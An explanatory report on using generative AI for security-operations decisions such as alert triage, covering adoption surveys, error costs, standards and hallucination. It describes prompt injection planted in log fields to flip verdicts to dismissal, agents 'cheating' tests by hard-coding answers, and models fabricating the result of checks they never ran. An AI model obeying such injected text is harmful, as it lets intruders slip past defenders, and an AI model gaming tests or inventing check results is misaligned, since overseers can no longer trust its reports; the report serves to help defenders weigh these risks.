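# Trustworthiness, safety and resilience of generative AI used in cybersecurity decisions

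## How generative AI is used in security decisions

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code from statistical patterns in large collections of existing material. The most important kind in cybersecurity is the large language model. According to CERT-EU's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide for European Union bodies, developers train such a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across vast amounts of text, and may then train it further for a particular job such as conversation. The finished model responds to text with more text, such as an answer to a question or a summary of ten pages of technical records.

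Security teams now use large language models to judge warnings of possible attacks, summarise incidents, rank software flaws and recommend or carry out countermeasures. An AI security tool is a product or system that uses such a model to inform or make these decisions for defenders. How far people may rely on the tool depends on whether its judgements prove sound when someone acts on them.

### From log entry to response

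A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It relies on logs, which are running records of events on a computer or network, such as a login, a request for a web page or a change to a file. A central system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects the logs and compares them with detection rules. When entries match a rule, the system raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents named alerts from security software on laptops and servers as a trigger for a SOC response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 77% named reports from users.

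One kind of alert in the test from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) is triggered when a web server rejects repeated requests from a single address as faulty. The cause could be a misconfigured program or someone guessing the names of hidden pages, a common early step in an intrusion.

The first decision on the alert, called triage, is whether to dismiss it as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst for further work. Many alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation, as when an administrator scans the company's own network. The alert alone is rarely enough to make the decision. In their sample, all 33 alerts from the repeated-errors rule belonged to an attack, but only three of the 276 alerts from a rule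 about encrypted connections did.

A language model on its own can only read the alert and reply. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it investigate further in several steps, choosing each step based on earlier results. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and the program carries out. Tsegai and colleagues gave their agents five operations for querying a live SIEM. The agents could fetch related alerts by rule, machine and time, search security records for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and find out which machine an identifier belonged to. For the web-server alert, an agent might check what else the address did that hour, then check whether the server has raised the same alert every night for a month, and then return a verdict with a written justification.

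If the verdict is to escalate, an analyst reconstructs what happened and consults threat intelligence, information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. The analyst may find that the server runs software with a known flaw. Such flaws have a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is the flaw in the Log4j logging library that administrators worldwide hurried to fix in December 2021. The team then contains the incident by blocking the address, disconnecting the server or disabling an account. Afterwards, it repairs the damage and writes up the incident. If the verdict is to dismiss, the alert is closed and usually gets no further review.

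### The decisions in which models take part

Models are now used in most of these steps. Bromiley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that incident investigation was the most common use of AI among practitioners, at 47%, followed by anomaly detection and automated incident response at 39% each. Anomaly detection had been the most common use a year earlier. For generative AI in particular, the most common tasks were analysing logs (56%), explaining threats (51%) and writing code (50%).

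Triage is the most frequent security decision. Incident summaries also affect decisions, because the colleague who takes over an incident at the end of a shift acts on what the summary contains and may never see what it left out. In Bromiley's survey, 40% of respondents use generative AI to write incident reports.

Threat intelligence reaches defenders largely as prose in vendors' reports and government notices, and a model can explain it or extract the addresses and techniques it describes. An error at this stage can affect several kinds of work. Among Crowley's respondents, 68% apply threat intelligence to incident response, 61% to threat hunting (the search for intruders whom no alert has revealed), 56% to network defence and 50% to vulnerability management. In vulnerability assessment, a model uses a flaw's description to estimate how severe it is and how much it matters on the organisation's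 own machines. Administrators who follow these estimates install fixes in order of estimated priority, so a flaw ranked too low stays open.

CERT-EU also lists the automated writing of detection rules as a common use. A rule that is too narrow can miss an attack, leaving no alert to triage. In containment, which follows triage, a model recommends or starts a change to working systems.

Evidence from outside the industry is similar. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The most common use discussed was support for investigation and incident response, followed by scripting and reporting. Posters mentioned general products such as ChatGPT far more often than specialised security products, though the specialised ones were more strongly associated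 with automated triage and response. Nobody can verify who the posters were, and the posts stop more than a year before December 2026.

### Advice, approval and acting alone

AI security tools differ in how much they do without a person. Some only produce a verdict, ranking or summary, and a person does everything else. Others prepare a step, such as disabling an account, and carry it out once someone confirms. Others carry out their decisions without confirmation, though people may review the record later.

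If nobody reviews the alerts that a triage tool closes, the tool is acting alone, and closing alerts is the decision that matters most for missing an attack. Buyers may misplace such a tool on this scale as advisory because it changes no settings and disconnects no machines.

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, gives the most detailed breakdown of how much autonomy SOCs give AI. Among respondents, 13% limited AI to read-only triage, and 44% had it recommend actions that a human then executed. Another 30% let it execute low-risk actions automatically, and 13% also let it execute medium-risk ones. None gave it full autonomy. Before an alert could be closed, 57% required a human to review the AI's verdict, which suggests that many SOCs let AI close at least some alerts without human review.

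In Bromiley's survey, 7% of AI users called their deployment fully autonomous, which seems to conflict with this, but the survey option meant operation "with very little oversight" rather than none. Nath and colleagues found the same ordering in their posts, with decision support most common, triage with a human in the loop less common and full autonomy rare. This fits the posters' doubts about handing over high-stakes work.

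### How many teams use these tools

Adoption has risen fast. CERT-EU cites a 2024 survey in which 22% of organisations used generative AI for security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran the survey for Google Cloud. The 2026 surveys found much higher rates, but all of them were backed by companies with something to sell.

The SANS Institute, which ran both SANS surveys, sells security training. Dataminr, which sells AI-based risk alerts, lists itself as a sponsor of the SOC survey on its page *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*. The SANS Institute (2026) lists fourteen sponsors for the AI survey, which drew on 536 practitioners. Press articles reported two other surveys. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) covers one by Dropzone AI, and TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers one that the Ponemon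 Institute ran for Crogl.

| Survey, 2026 | Adoption figure | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Crowley, June | 79% use AI or machine-learning tools: 36% in a defined workflow, 43% outside one | SANS sells training; Dataminr is a sponsor |
| Bromiley, July | 78% use AI in their security strategy; 27% of those users call the deployment mature | Sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Fortinet; the author works at Prophet Security |
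| Kohgadai, August | 40% run AI in the SOC; 56% are piloting or evaluating it | Prophet Security sells AI agents for SOCs |
| Kelly, November | 39% use AI in full production; 39% use it for autonomous investigations | Dropzone AI sells AI agents for SOCs |
| TechSpective, March | 62% have adopted some AI; 57% of those with a SOC use it there | Crogl sells AI for SOCs |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Crowley's 79% covers any machine-learning tool, including kinds that predate language models, and counts an analyst who pastes a log entry into a chatbot as a user. The figures near 40% cover only tools in regular operation. Two competing vendors arrived at almost the same number, but this is weak confirmation because both had reason to want a high one and may well have surveyed similar people. The vendors' figures for the average share of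 alerts that go uninvestigated are far apart, at 28% in Kohgadai and 55% in the Dropzone survey. A cautious reading is that most SOCs use AI somewhere and that fewer than half have made a dedicated tool part of routine work.

The uninvestigated alerts are also the best argument for adoption, because for many of them the alternative to an imperfect tool is no investigation at all. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep up. In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material.

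### Why reliance is hard in this field

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a tool's performance because few alerts come from attacks. Even in the sample that Tsegai and colleagues built around a four-day attack, only 225 of 1,247 alerts were attack-related, so a tool that dismissed everything would have been right 82% of the time. In live operations, attacks account for an even smaller share of alerts. Suppose that 10 alerts in 10,000 come from attacks, and that a tool escalates nine of them along with 2% of the harmless alerts. Analysts would receive about 209 alerts, of which roughly 200 would be false alarms (harmless activity escalated as an attack). The tool's overall accuracy would be 98%, lower than the 99.9% achieved by dismissing all 10,000 alerts. The missed-attack rate, which is the share of attack alerts that a tool wrongly dismisses, is therefore the number to ask for. In this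 example, it is 10% for the tool that escalates alerts, compared with 100% for dismissing them all.

Attackers also write part of the evidence, because logs record what outsiders send, including the page names they request and the user names they try. An intruder with enough access can delete or alter records afterwards. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation, treats incomplete data as inevitable and lists attackers' tampering, unreliable log collection and lossy compression among the causes. Using a language model adds the risk of prompt injection, because the model reads this material as text. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow it, or be swayed by it, against the user's interest. An attacker can place such text in a log field.

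The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. A false alarm takes about 75 minutes to investigate on average, by Kohgadai's figures, while a missed attack can leave an intruder undetected for weeks. If a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, dismissing an alert makes sense only when the probability of an attack is below *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is a thousand times as harmful, that threshold is about one in a thousand, so an alert that is only "probably harmless" still warrants investigation. This calculation treats *F* as fixed, but false alarms in large numbers use up the attention that real attacks need, so each one does more harm as they accumulate. For containment, a false alarm can even be worse than a miss, since a tool that wrongly disconnects a payment system causes an outage.

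Lastly, a SOC may never learn whether a decision was correct. An analyst who investigates an escalated alert will often discover that it was a false alarm. Nobody investigates a dismissed alert, so a missed attack looks the same as a correct dismissal until the damage shows, if it ever does. After months of monitoring its tool, a SOC can therefore know a lot about the tool's false alarms but almost nothing about the attacks it missed. In Bromiley's survey, 45% of practitioners measured time and cost savings from AI, but only 25% tracked recall, the share of real threats that it caught.

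### Older models in the tests, newer models in the news

Researchers work around the missing answers by replaying recorded attacks in which they know which events were hostile. This takes time, and many published tests used models older or smaller than those of December 2026. Tsegai and colleagues' October 2026 paper, for example, used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its reference model. Error rates from such tests may well be too high for a current model on the same task, but only a new test can show by how much. The older results are still useful evidence of the kinds of mistake to look for.

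Recent successes in attack tests do not by themselves show that models have reliable defensive judgement. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), models had to find and exploit a way through a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no route. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. This is highly skilled security research, and knowing how intrusions work probably helps a model recognise one. But a model attacking a network can tell whether it has got in, and can try again if it hasn't. A model triaging an ambiguous log entry gets no such signal about whether its verdict is right.

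## What trustworthy, safe and resilient mean, and what official texts require

A security team has to decide how far to rely on an AI security tool before it can see most of the tool's mistakes. "Trustworthy" usually describes a tool that the team has good grounds to rely on. Vendors, standards bodies and legislators mean different things by "trustworthy", "safe", "secure" and "resilient", and a tool can easily have one of these qualities without the others.

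### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of a tool for a stated use. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat it as whether people have good reason to rely on a system for its intended use. Trust is an attitude, such as an analyst's confidence that a tool's verdicts are sound, whereas reliance is an act, such as closing an alert because the tool called it harmless.

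Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. People may trust a poor tool after a polished demonstration, and a SOC with too few analysts may rely on a tool that nobody there trusts, because otherwise no one would look at the alerts. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, about generative AI in software engineering. One of them, who modernises business software, said "I don't trust AI at all", yet his organisation runs autonomous agents to analyse old systems. He trusts the checks around the agents. The adoption surveys of SOCs also measure reliance, so a high figure is not evidence that the tools are trustworthy.

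The stated use has to be specific enough to test. "Triage" is too broad because it doesn't specify which alerts the tool judges, who wrote the evidence it reads, whether it may close an alert, or whether anyone checks its verdicts. A model might be trustworthy for drafting summaries of laptop alerts when the analyst has the log entries on the same screen, but untrustworthy for closing overnight alerts from a public web server, where outsiders write much of the log and nobody checks the verdict until morning, if at all.

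### Safety, security and resilience

A tool is safe if its advice and actions do no unacceptable harm. In a SOC, harm may come from an action, such as disconnecting a working payment system, or from advice, such as ranking a serious flaw too low. Closing an alert that nobody reviews counts as an action here, but only adding a comment does not, because an analyst still reviews the alert.

Pu and colleagues define security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and information. An AI security tool is therefore secure if attackers cannot read the logs it holds, change its verdicts or disable it. Prompt injection mainly threatens integrity, since it can change a verdict from "escalate" to "dismiss". It can also threaten confidentiality if the tool can send data elsewhere.

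A tool is resilient if it keeps working under strain, degrades acceptably when it cannot work fully, and recovers afterwards. The strain can come from an attack, a cloud provider's outage, or a faulty update that triples the number of alerts. A triage tool degrades acceptably if it passes the alerts it cannot process to analysts, most severe first, rather than closing or losing them. Recovery includes rechecking the verdicts the tool gave while it was faulty.

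Recovery can be the hardest of these. A defence architect told Bosch and colleagues about an internal test in which a prompt injection made his organisation's ship-surveillance system produce output about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy he could offer was a full reset, which also erased everything the system had learned. In a SOC, a reset could erase months of knowledge about which alerts are routine, probably during an incident.

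Published lists of these qualities divide them differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US federal agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and counts security and resilience together as one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) lists six dimensions and separates security from "safety and operational robustness". Both lists also include other qualities, such as privacy and fairness. Safety, security and resilience don't cover whether a system gives correct answers in ordinary use, which NIST and Pu and colleagues include under validity and reliability. A buyer who reads that a product is "secure and trustworthy" should therefore ask which of these qualities the vendor tested.

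### The definitions applied to three tools

The first case is an accurate tool that attackers can manipulate. Suppose it wrongly dismisses 2% of attack alerts in a test on ordinary logs, but 60% when the attacker has planted text in a log field. If one attacker in a hundred plants such text, the tool misses 2.6% of attacks overall, which still looks excellent. If half of them do, the same tool misses 31%. The result of a test on past attacks depends on what those attackers did, and attackers have good reason to change their behaviour once they learn what works. The tool may still be trustworthy for summarising documents that only the company's own staff can edit, but not for closing alerts whose evidence outsiders help to write.

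A secure tool can still be wrong often. For example, it might wrongly dismiss three in ten alerts about real attacks, even though nobody can alter its inputs, steal its data or take over its account. Its safety depends on what it is allowed to do. If analysts investigate every alert anyway and the tool only suggests where to start, its errors mostly waste time. If it closes alerts on its own, three attacks in ten get past triage without any effort by the attacker. A security certificate for such a tool would be accurate, but a buyer could easily mistake it for proof that the tool's decisions are reliable.

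The missed-attack rate that matters to an organisation is the one for the tool and the team together. A tool that escalates every alert misses nothing, can't be swayed by planted text, gives perfectly consistent verdicts, and could be replaced during an outage by a few lines of ordinary code, but it is useless for triage. Fuchs's figure for large organisations was more than 3,000 alerts a day, and Kohgadai's for investigating a false alarm was 75 minutes. At those rates, the escalated alerts would take 3,750 hours of work a day, or about 470 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A team with time for 300 alerts, chosen at random, would leave nine attacks in ten unexamined, even though the tool itself missed none.

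Anyone who claims that a triage tool is trustworthy therefore needs to report both kinds of error, measured with and without interference from attackers, and state what the tool is allowed to do on its own, rather than give a single score.

### Checks outside the model

Bosch and colleagues interviewed practitioners from telecoms, defence, banking, aviation, government and other fields, who largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else. Generative AI fits this description badly because its output varies and its errors look much like its correct answers. Even a tool that is usually right is therefore hard to rely on, which a development lead in airline crew planning called the "8 out of 10 correct" problem.

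They differed over how to establish trustworthiness, and several looked to safeguards outside the model. The practitioner who said he did not trust AI at all pointed to human validation, risk assessment and quality gates, which an output must pass before anyone uses it. The head of a national digital platform required other software to mask citizens' raw personal data before it reached the model. A telecoms architect wanted separate AI systems to produce the code and the guardrails around it, just as developers should not be the only testers of their own work.

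One episode shows why such checks matter. Engineers gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. It went off course after the third obstacle, and its kill switch stopped it. The consultant who told the story blamed the missing tests rather than the autonomy.

Bosch and colleagues sort the practitioners' approaches into four types. Containment means treating the model as untrusted and building protection around it. Engineering trust comes from staged tests and risk analysis. Statistical trust means accepting a stated margin of error and monitoring for drift away from it. Operational trust comes from measuring results in use. This suits airline planning, where thousands of crew members see the schedule and complain about problems. The researchers warn that it works poorly when failures are silent, and a missed attack gives almost no sign that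 anything went wrong.

The study is more useful as a record of the interviewees' reasoning than as a measure of opinion. The researchers found the 18 interviewees through their own networks and recommendations, and only some of the 18 explicitly argued for outside checks. The study was also about software engineering, where a team can run the code to see whether it works, whereas no such test exists for a verdict on an ambiguous alert.

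That difference limits how far the practitioners' view applies to security decisions. Outside checks work well on actions. For example, a rule that the tool may never disable an administrator's account holds however bad the model's judgement is. Dismissals are harder to check, because the checker has to recognise an attack that the model missed. Another model with the same evidence and similar training may well miss it too, and using a person reduces the work the tool saves. The safety of dismissals therefore still depends heavily on the model itself.

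### NIST's voluntary texts

Official texts contain many of the same ideas, but their legal force varies. NIST's framework dates from January 2023 and is voluntary for anyone who designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Under its four functions, an organisation assigns responsibility for the AI system (govern), describes its use and who its errors could harm (map), assesses it against the seven characteristics (measure), and then deals with the risks in order of importance (manage). NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

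In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI. A profile applies a general framework to one technology or setting, and this one lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Three of the risks bear directly on AI security tools. The first is confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination, in which a model presents as fact something that neither the evidence nor real-world facts support. The second, information security, includes prompt injection. The third, "human-AI configuration", includes automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

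NIST is revising the framework. It reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These deletions should not affect the framework's usefulness to a SOC. A further profile, for critical infrastructure, may matter more. Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose it in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a NIST concept note from April. It would cover both office computing and the systems that control industrial machinery.

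The NIST text closest to the subject is a draft from December 2025, numbered IR 8596. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and note what AI changes for each. They consider AI in three roles: as something to protect, as a means of defence and as a weapon for attackers. Most of the advice for AI security tools is in the notes on defence, and it covers the whole life of a tool:

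- **Before use:** run tests that include hostile inputs, and block deployment if safety or quality drops. Name the leaders who approve automated defence and the people responsible for actions such as automatic blocking.
- **Verdicts:** combine human checks with confidence thresholds that show whether an output is reliable enough to act on. Report findings with their context and a confidence score, and compare the tool's estimate of an incident's scope with known facts.
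- **Actions:** require human approval or a policy-based check before the tool changes the network or uses special privileges.
- **Failure:** arrange automatic failover to a trusted version of the model, reserve computing power for use during incidents, and decide in advance what will trigger a rollback.

Megas and colleagues recommend measuring precision (the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks), recall (the share of real attacks that the tool catches) and the override rate (how often people reject the tool's verdict). The draft gives no figures for these measures or for the confidence thresholds.

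This advice is sensible and would catch much of what goes wrong with the three tools described earlier, but it covers missed attacks less thoroughly. The draft's examples of goals for AI are fewer false positives and faster triage, and a tool can reach both by dismissing more alerts. Megas and colleagues warn elsewhere that reducing false positives may lead to missed detections. But they rate rules on human review as a high priority and measuring precision and recall as only a moderate one. They call these priorities subjective and expect organisations to adjust them, but a SOC that followed their order could set up its reviews before knowing which errors reviewers should look for. They also don't explain how to measure recall when nobody investigates the dismissed alerts. The override rate doesn't capture these misses, because people can only override verdicts they see.

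The draft is still some way from final. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, the agency is reviewing public comments and held three working sessions in April and May 2026. The "SI" in the new name stands for "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies must use instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026. Earlier documents keep their old wording.

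The same order renamed NIST's control overlays for AI. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as access restrictions and logging, and an overlay is a selection of those controls for one kind of system. The *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page lists five planned overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. It has not yet published drafts of the overlays for generative assistants and agents, which would apply most directly to AI security tools.

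Even a finished overlay would address only security, because the project aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A tool that wrongly dismisses three attack alerts in ten could still satisfy every control.

Federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, so a final overlay would probably matter more to them than to private companies. Voluntary texts can also gain force indirectly. Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. In that case, a company that suffered a breach after its tool closed the alert that could have exposed the attack might have to explain why it had never measured the tool's recall.

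### Joint guidance from CISA, the NCSC and their partners

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from several other countries issued two relevant guides in 2025. *AI Data Security*, from May, covers the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. It describes three dangers: a compromised data supplier, deliberately altered data, and drift, the gradual change that makes live data unlike the data a model learned from. It recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. A SOC would most obviously apply this advice to the logs and threat intelligence that a tool reads. But a signature only proves that nobody changed a log entry after the server wrote it, so it doesn't protect against hostile text that an outsider sent to the server before then.

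*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from December 2025, is for operators of industrial systems such as power stations and water plants. The agencies advise them to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a given use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes in place. This guidance is mostly about physical safety. It also matters to security teams whose AI tools could isolate a controller that keeps a pump running, because stopping an intruder that way might cause an accident.

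The NCSC gave a more pointed warning about prompt injection the same month, arguing that it may never be fully fixed because a language model has no firm boundary between the instructions it should follow and the data it should only read. It advised reducing the likelihood of an attack and limiting what a manipulated model could do. This advice gives a government agency's support to practitioners who rely on containment.

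### The EU AI Act

Unlike the texts from NIST, CISA and the NCSC, the AI Act is binding law. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its requirements for accuracy and human oversight apply to those it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have fewer duties.

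Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A legal requirement cannot establish how well people perform this role in security work.

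Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The systems must also cope with errors and faults, for instance through backups or fail-safe plans, and resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through poisoned training data and deceptive inputs. The article treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements but sets no minimum level for any of them. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

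Whether any of this applies to an AI security tool depends on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, such as water-pressure monitors. It adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify, which suggests that an alert-triage tool at an electricity company falls outside this entry.

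Most AI security tools therefore appear to fall outside this category, however important the organisation that uses them. The exclusion appears in a recital, though, and a recital guides the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles. It also covers only products intended "solely" for cybersecurity, so the provider of a product that monitors an industrial network for both intruders and dangerous pressure readings could hardly rely on it. A tool might also be high-risk under a different entry. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, and software that scores employees as possible insider threats may come close to that description.

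The exclusion has a reasonable basis if "safety" means physical safety, since a missed intrusion at a water company does not by itself injure anyone. It is odd under the broader meaning that suits a SOC. An intruder whom a tool has missed may switch off the pumps, and the Act would have regulated the pressure monitor but not the tool that could have prevented the attack.

The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. High-risk AI systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, have until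 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

The Article 50 duty to disclose when people are dealing with an AI system took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, but it has little bearing on whether a triage verdict is right. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. The delay changes little for AI security tools, because recital 55 would have kept most of them out of the high-risk category anyway.

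| Text | Status in December 2026 | Whom it addresses | Binding? | What it has in place of a numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Current, under revision | Anyone who develops or uses AI | No | Each organisation's own risk tolerance |
| NIST generative AI profile | Current since July 2024 | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI | No | Suggested actions for 12 risks |
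| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; comments under review | Any organisation that uses AI or faces AI-enabled attacks | No | Error measures and confidence thresholds without figures |
| NIST control overlays | One concept paper and one outline | Developers and users of AI systems | No | Security controls |
| Joint guides of 2025 | Current | Users of AI data; industrial operators | No | Good practices |
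| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, but most AI security tools appear to fall outside | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider declares |

### Who should set the thresholds

None of these texts sets a maximum missed-attack rate, which is reasonable because the costs of error differ so much between organisations. If a missed attack costs a small online shop 100 times as much as a false alarm, the shop should dismiss an alert only when the probability of an attack is below about 1%. For a power-grid operator, the ratio might be 10,000, and the limit would be about 0.01%. A single limit for both would make the shop investigate too many alerts or let the operator dismiss too many.

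The same tool also performs differently on different networks, so a missed-attack rate measured on one company's alerts may not hold at another with different machines and attackers. A legal limit would therefore need a standard test, and vendors would tune their products to pass it. A practitioner in Bosch and colleagues' study said that evaluators already have to check whether agents are "cheating", for instance by hard-coding answers that pass a test without solving the problem. A vendor could meet a limit on missed attacks alone even more easily, just by escalating more alerts.

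One argument against leaving thresholds to users is that many lack the data to set them. A SOC needs to estimate its own missed-attack rate to choose a sensible limit, and few organisations see enough confirmed attacks to do that well. Most practitioners in Bromiley's survey did not track recall. In practice, the decision may pass to the vendor, who sets the default and chooses which figures to advertise. Expert buyers have trouble too. The defence architect told Bosch and colleagues that procurement organisations "struggle to define" an acceptable margin of error for a system whose output varies, even when they accept that it needs one.

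Mistakes can also harm people outside the organisation that uses the tool. When a hospital's tool closes the wrong alert, patients lose their privacy and may have their surgery cancelled. An organisation that weighs only its own losses will tolerate more missed attacks than its patients or customers would want, which is the usual argument for minimum public standards in other fields.

Numerical targets are normal in safety engineering. An architect of driver-assistance systems in the same study works towards fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. He also told the researchers that the industry lacks the tools and methods to show that an AI system meets such a target. His example shows that engineers can work with a strict figure, but that the figure is of little use until someone can test against it.

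In most cases, the most defensible approach is probably to standardise the measurement and let users set the limit. Vendors would publish the missed-attack rate and the number of false alarms for named kinds of alert, with and without planted text. Each SOC could then set its limit according to what each kind of error costs it. A public minimum would make most sense for tools that close alerts without review in essential services, because the harm there falls mainly on outsiders who had no part in the choice. Article 15's duty to declare accuracy goes some way towards such disclosure. But as long as recital 55 keeps most AI security tools out of the high-risk category, the article does not require their vendors to declare anything, and buyers will have to ask for the figures themselves.

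## Hallucination: what is counted and how often it happens

A buyer who asks a vendor for error figures may get a hallucination rate, which is how often the model presents unsupported content as fact. Published rates for security tasks range from 0% to 100%. Most can't be compared directly because researchers counted different things and divided by different totals.

### Four kinds of fabrication

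An invented entity is a name or number for something that does not exist. For example, an analyst asks which flaw an intruder used, and the model answers with a CVE identifier that nobody has assigned. Models can also invent IP addresses and the names of malware and software packages.

A claim can be unsupported even when everything it mentions is real. An incident summary might state that the intruder copied the customer database when none of the log entries given to the tool shows copying. The claim may turn out to be true, but the tool had no evidence for it, and a colleague who reads only the summary cannot tell that it is unsupported.

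A model may also output the result of a check it never ran, such as a lookup showing that a suspicious file is clean. This is probably the most dangerous kind of hallucination in a SOC, because analysts treat a completed check as a reason to stop investigating.

An invented remedy is advice that relies on something unreal, such as an update the vendor never released or a setting the product doesn't have. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) measured a similar problem in code written by five newer models. In that code, 47 of the 403 Python modules (packages of reusable code) and 21 of the 325 JavaScript packages did not exist. Trying to install such a package usually produces an error, unless an attacker has published something harmful under that name.

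Drawing a wrong conclusion from true facts is a different problem from fabricating facts. For example, a tool might correctly report that an administrator's account logged in at 3 a.m. from a new laptop and copied 40 files, but wrongly dismiss the alert as routine maintenance. Published definitions often mix the two problems. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026), a research plan, lists incorrect severity ratings alongside fabricated CVE identifiers, although a wrong rating can come from poor judgement about a real flaw.

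### What the rate is divided by

Suppose a tool invents 1% of the facts it states. If a typical answer contains ten facts and the errors are independent, about 10% of answers contain at least one invented fact. If a full investigation contains 100 facts, about 63% of investigations do. All three rates describe the same tool, and a vendor has an incentive to advertise the rate per fact because it is the lowest.

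The most useful rate depends on how people use the output. An analyst who checks each address before blocking it needs the rate per address, while a manager who acts on a whole summary needs the rate per summary. For an agent that works through many steps, the rate per run measures how often something went wrong along the way, but not whether the error reached the final verdict.

Even a per-item hallucination rate depends on how strictly researchers judge each item. *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (2025) reports the share of separate parts of the generated descriptions that are hallucinated, and counts a part as hallucinated if it contains even one fabricated detail.

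### Identifiers recalled from memory

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT between April and June 2024 on 100 real CVE identifiers and 100 fake ones. A script generated the fakes in the correct format, and the researchers confirmed that none were in the US National Vulnerability Database. ChatGPT, which had no access to a database, wrote a plausible security advisory for 96% of the real identifiers and 97% of the fakes. When the researchers asked whether the fake identifiers were real, ChatGPT flagged none of them as fake.

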